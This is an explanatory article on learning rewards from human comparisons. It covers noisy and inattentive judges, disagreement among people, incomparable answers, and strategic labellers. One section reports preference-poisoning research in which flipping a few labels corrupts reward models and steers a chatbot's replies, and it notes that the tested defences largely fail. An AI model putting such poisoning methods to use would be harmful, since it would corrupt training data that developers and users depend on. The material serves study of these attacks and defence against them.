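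- a teacher that calls two clips equal when their returns differ by less than a threshold

The thresholds rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 25 points in an average clip, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on four simulated tasks, with ten runs each. A two-legged and a four-legged robot had to walk, and a robot arm had to press a button and, in a separate task, sweep an object into a hole. Wrong labels hurt performance the most. Both methods learned fairly well from the ideal teacher and from those that skipped comparisons or declared ties, but they often did badly with the mistaken and random teachers.

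On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties produced better agents than the ideal teacher. One possible reason is that the ideal teacher has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which exaggerates the difference between them. Leaving out these labels won't help every agent. In the drawer-opening experiments described earlier, the planner failed because it lacked labels for such close pairs.

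The mistaken and random teachers do harm in different ways. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain the mistaken teacher's labels, unlike the random teacher's. Suppose clip A is better than B, B is better than C, and the mistaken teacher picks the better clip 90% of the time in every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts 90% for A over B only if A's reward is 2.2 points higher, and B's reward must exceed C's by the same amount. A's reward is then 4.4 points above C's, so the formula predicts 98.8% for that pair instead of 90%.

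The random teacher's errors average out with enough labels, but there may not be enough in a robot task. At the start of training, most clips have similarly low returns. If two clips' returns differ by half a point, the random teacher prefers the worse one 38% of the time.

The 2017 method assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which should help with the mistaken teacher. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this correction on the two-legged robot and found only a marginal gain. Because a random choice between two options is wrong half the time, the correction allows for 5% wrong answers, and the teacher gave 10%.

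Later methods try to find and remove wrong labels. *RIME* (2024) reports that such filtering makes PEBBLE-style training much more robust on simulated robots, though it still needs more labels as the error rate rises. *TREND* (2025) combines filtering with a few expert demonstrations to handle labels from vision-language models, which can be wrong up to 40% of the time. The evidence for both methods comes from simulated errors or machine judges. The B-Pref teachers also judge by partial return, not regret, so the ranking of flaws could differ with people.

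### Differences that judges overlook

A robot that puts a glass down one centimetre from the edge of a table looks much like one that puts it down safely. If judges comparing clips of the two split evenly, a reward model learns to score the clips about equally. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the clips are similar in quality from pairs that are hard to judge because the difference is hidden.

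In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing clip A over clip B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are

default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B).

The default represents habits such as favouring the clip on the left. With no default, a reward difference of 4 and an attention of 0.1 give log-odds of 0.4, so 60% of judges choose the better clip. A difference of 0.4 and an attention of 1 give the same 60%, so no number of labels is enough on its own to distinguish the two cases.

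Attention only rescales the reward when it is the same for every pair, but if it varies between pairs, the reward model can rank clips wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
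| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit assigns scores of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. The reward model ranks B first because C's faults are easy to see next to B but hard to see next to A.

Low attention is also expensive when it does leave some signal. To decide which of two clips is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least

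3.24 / (attention × true difference)²

labels, even if it knows the level of attention. For a difference of 1, that is 324 labels at an attention of 0.1 and 1,296 at 0.05. Giving judges more time or a slow-motion replay may therefore do more than paying for additional labels.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. But the votes came from many people asking different questions, which can also create circular patterns.

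Response times might help to distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that the choices did not. But the experiment had no hidden differences like the one in the glass example, and a judge who fails to notice a problem might answer quickly.

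### One reward for people who disagree

Even perfectly attentive judges leave out how much they care. Suppose a delivery robot in an office can cut through a lounge or go round it. For 60% of the staff the shortcut is better by 1 point, because parcels arrive a little sooner. For the other 40%, who work in the lounge, it is worse by 10 points. The average effect of the shortcut is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

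so a developer who wants the greatest average benefit should send the robot round.

If everyone picks the route they like better, 60% of the labels favour the shortcut, and the reward model scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the detour. The labels would be the same if the people in the lounge minded the shortcut by only 0.1 points, in which case it really would be better on average. An agent that maximises this reward cuts through the lounge every time, even though only 60% of the labels favour that route.

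Random errors can convey some of the missing information, as they can with a single judge. If each person chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the people who gain 1 point would pick the shortcut 73% of the time, and the people in the lounge almost never would. The shortcut would get 44% of the labels and lose. But the labels would still look the same for a dislike of 10 points as for one of 100.

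In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is where a person works. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every pair of options, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

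With two options this is a majority vote, but with more, the result also depends on which other options people compare. Suppose the robot can also wait until the lounge is empty. The 60% rank the shortcut first, the detour second and waiting last, while the 40% rank the detour first, waiting second and the shortcut last. The shortcut wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other options. The detour wins 40% against the shortcut and 100% against waiting, for an average of 70%. The reward model now gives the detour a higher reward than the shortcut, although nobody has changed their mind about the two original routes.

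A better algorithm can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from such comparisons will, for some population, rank options differently from their average value. The ranking is correct if the hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every option, but a lounge full of annoyed people doesn't act that way. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a system that always served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

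Their method predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single number, so the developer can spot disagreement by looking for wide ranges. They tested it on chatbot replies that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of ratings scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. With the new method, scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68% to 66%. In the office example, the same approach would favour the route with the less bad worst case, but it still could not show whether the people in the lounge mind by 10 points or by 0.1.

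### An expert who can't choose

A single judge can also have two conflicting aims. The 2017 method let people mark two clips as incomparable but discarded those pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "incomparable" answers as information about where the judge's aims conflict.

Their model gives each clip a separate score for each aim, such as speed and safety, and compares two clips by the differences between their scores. A clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of these differences grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences vary more from one aim to another. Suppose clip A beats clip B by 4 points on speed and loses by 4 on safety. The total difference is 0, so the ordinary formula predicts an even split. With typical settings, the new model gives "incomparable"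 a probability of 98%. If A were 4 points better on both aims, the model would predict a preference for A with a probability of 94%.

Unlimited answers of this sort determine the sum of the aims' scores, so an agent can always learn the policy that maximizes it. With two aims, they also determine the separate scores, except for which aim is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers. Drago and colleagues also prove that any model with these properties has a non-convex loss, unlike the ordinary formula, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution.

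This would not help the office robot. Everyone there has a clear favourite and would never answer "incomparable", because the conflict is between people.

### Deliberately flipped labels

Developers often collect comparisons from anonymous online workers, some of whom may want to corrupt the result. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can reverse 1% to 10% of the labels but can't alter the clips. The attacker wants to raise or lower the reward model's score for a chosen outcome.

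In the harder version of the test, the attacker had to promote the outcome that an uncorrupted reward model scored lowest. The attack succeeds if the corrupted model scores this outcome at least as high as another one. The table gives approximate success rates for the best attacks.

| Setting | Labels reversed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | 90% |
| Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
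| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.3% | 100% |

Turning the reward model against a good outcome was often easier. In Hopper, reversing 1% of the labels made the attack succeed nearly every time. Random errors in 5% to 10% of labels had done little harm in most of the Atari games tested in 2018, but an attacker's errors all shift the reward model in the same direction.

The chatbot data were the most vulnerable because they contained many near-identical replies to a limited set of questions. When Wu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on the corrupted reward, with 1% of labels reversed, it gave the attacker's chosen reply 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. They did not train robots or game-playing agents on the corrupted rewards, so the results for control tasks show damage only to the reward model. New comparisons of an agent's behaviour might expose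 some of that damage, unless the attacker labels those too.

A developer would have trouble noticing the attack. The reward models' accuracy on other comparisons fell only slightly, especially when the attacker reversed 5% of labels or fewer, and a preference that looks odd may be sincere. Wu and colleagues tried four defences designed for other kinds of poisoned data. Some search for unusual examples, one discards the labels that the model fits worst, and one adds noise in training so that no single label matters much. Adding noise worked best and made attacks considerably less successful in Hopper and Walker, but not in Reacher. With 10% of labels reversed, attacks on the simulated robots remained fairly successful against every defence. None of the defences they tried on the chatbot data had much effect.

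*Best-of-Venom* (2024) also found that detecting poisoned preferences didn't work for language models. Its attackers could add new pairs, and the same data was used to fit the reward model and fine-tune the language model. Using separate data for the two steps weakened the attack. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes the problem mathematically, from the attacker's side, to find out which training methods are harder to corrupt.

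The most practical protection may be to limit how much any one person contributes. In the data set that Wu and colleagues used for chatbots, 70 people labelled about 330,000 pairs, so four dishonest workers could control nearly 6% of the labels. They recommend hiring many annotators, giving each a small share, and taking a majority vote on every pair. But when people sincerely disagree, the vote removes the minority's answers along with the attacker's. In the office example, the reward model's training data would not show that 40% of the staff object to the shortcut.

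### Labellers who exaggerate

People who aren't hostile may still answer dishonestly to get the outcome they prefer. With three options in the office, the detour wins under honest answers, even though 60% of people prefer the shortcut. If that 60% falsely claim to prefer waiting to the detour, the detour's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, and the shortcut wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count has long been known to reward such tactics in elections.

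Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who care only about the resulting policy. Each labeller values behaviour by a weighted sum of features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value across labellers. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

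Suppose Anna cares only about speed and Ben only about quiet. Behaviour A scores 0.5 on both, and behaviour B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quiet. A is worth 1 in total and B only 0.75, so with honest labels the agent learns A. If Anna answers as though she disliked quiet as much as she likes speed, A appears to be worth 0 to her, and its apparent total falls to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the agent learns B, which is better for Anna and worse for Ben.

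The loss in this example is small. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof relies on a 1970s theorem about voting, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always choose one fixed voter's favourite or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose the rule always chooses the favourite policy of one of ten labellers. That policy is worth 1 to that labeller and nothing to the others, while a second policy is worth 0.99 to that labeller and 1 to each of the others. The rule chooses the first policy, which has an average value of 0.1, instead of the second, which has an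 average value of 0.999.

One compromise is to fit a separate reward function to each labeller, take the median weight on each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. If five people's weights on quietness are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the average and the median are 1. If the last person reports 100 instead of 3, the average rises to 20.4 but the median stays at 1. People can still gain slightly from lying because the method only estimates their weights, but the possible gain shrinks as each person provides more labels. The proof covers both single choices and tasks with many steps.

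Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the 1/k limit only by assuming that the agent can vary each feature independently of the others. A robot that gets louder as it speeds up violates this assumption. Their method also requires the developer to know who gave which label, and the policy approaches the best average only if the median weight is close to the average weight. In the office, if the weight on taking the shortcut is 1 for 60% of the staff and −10 for the rest, the average is −3.4 but the median is 1, so the robot, following the median, goes through the lounge.
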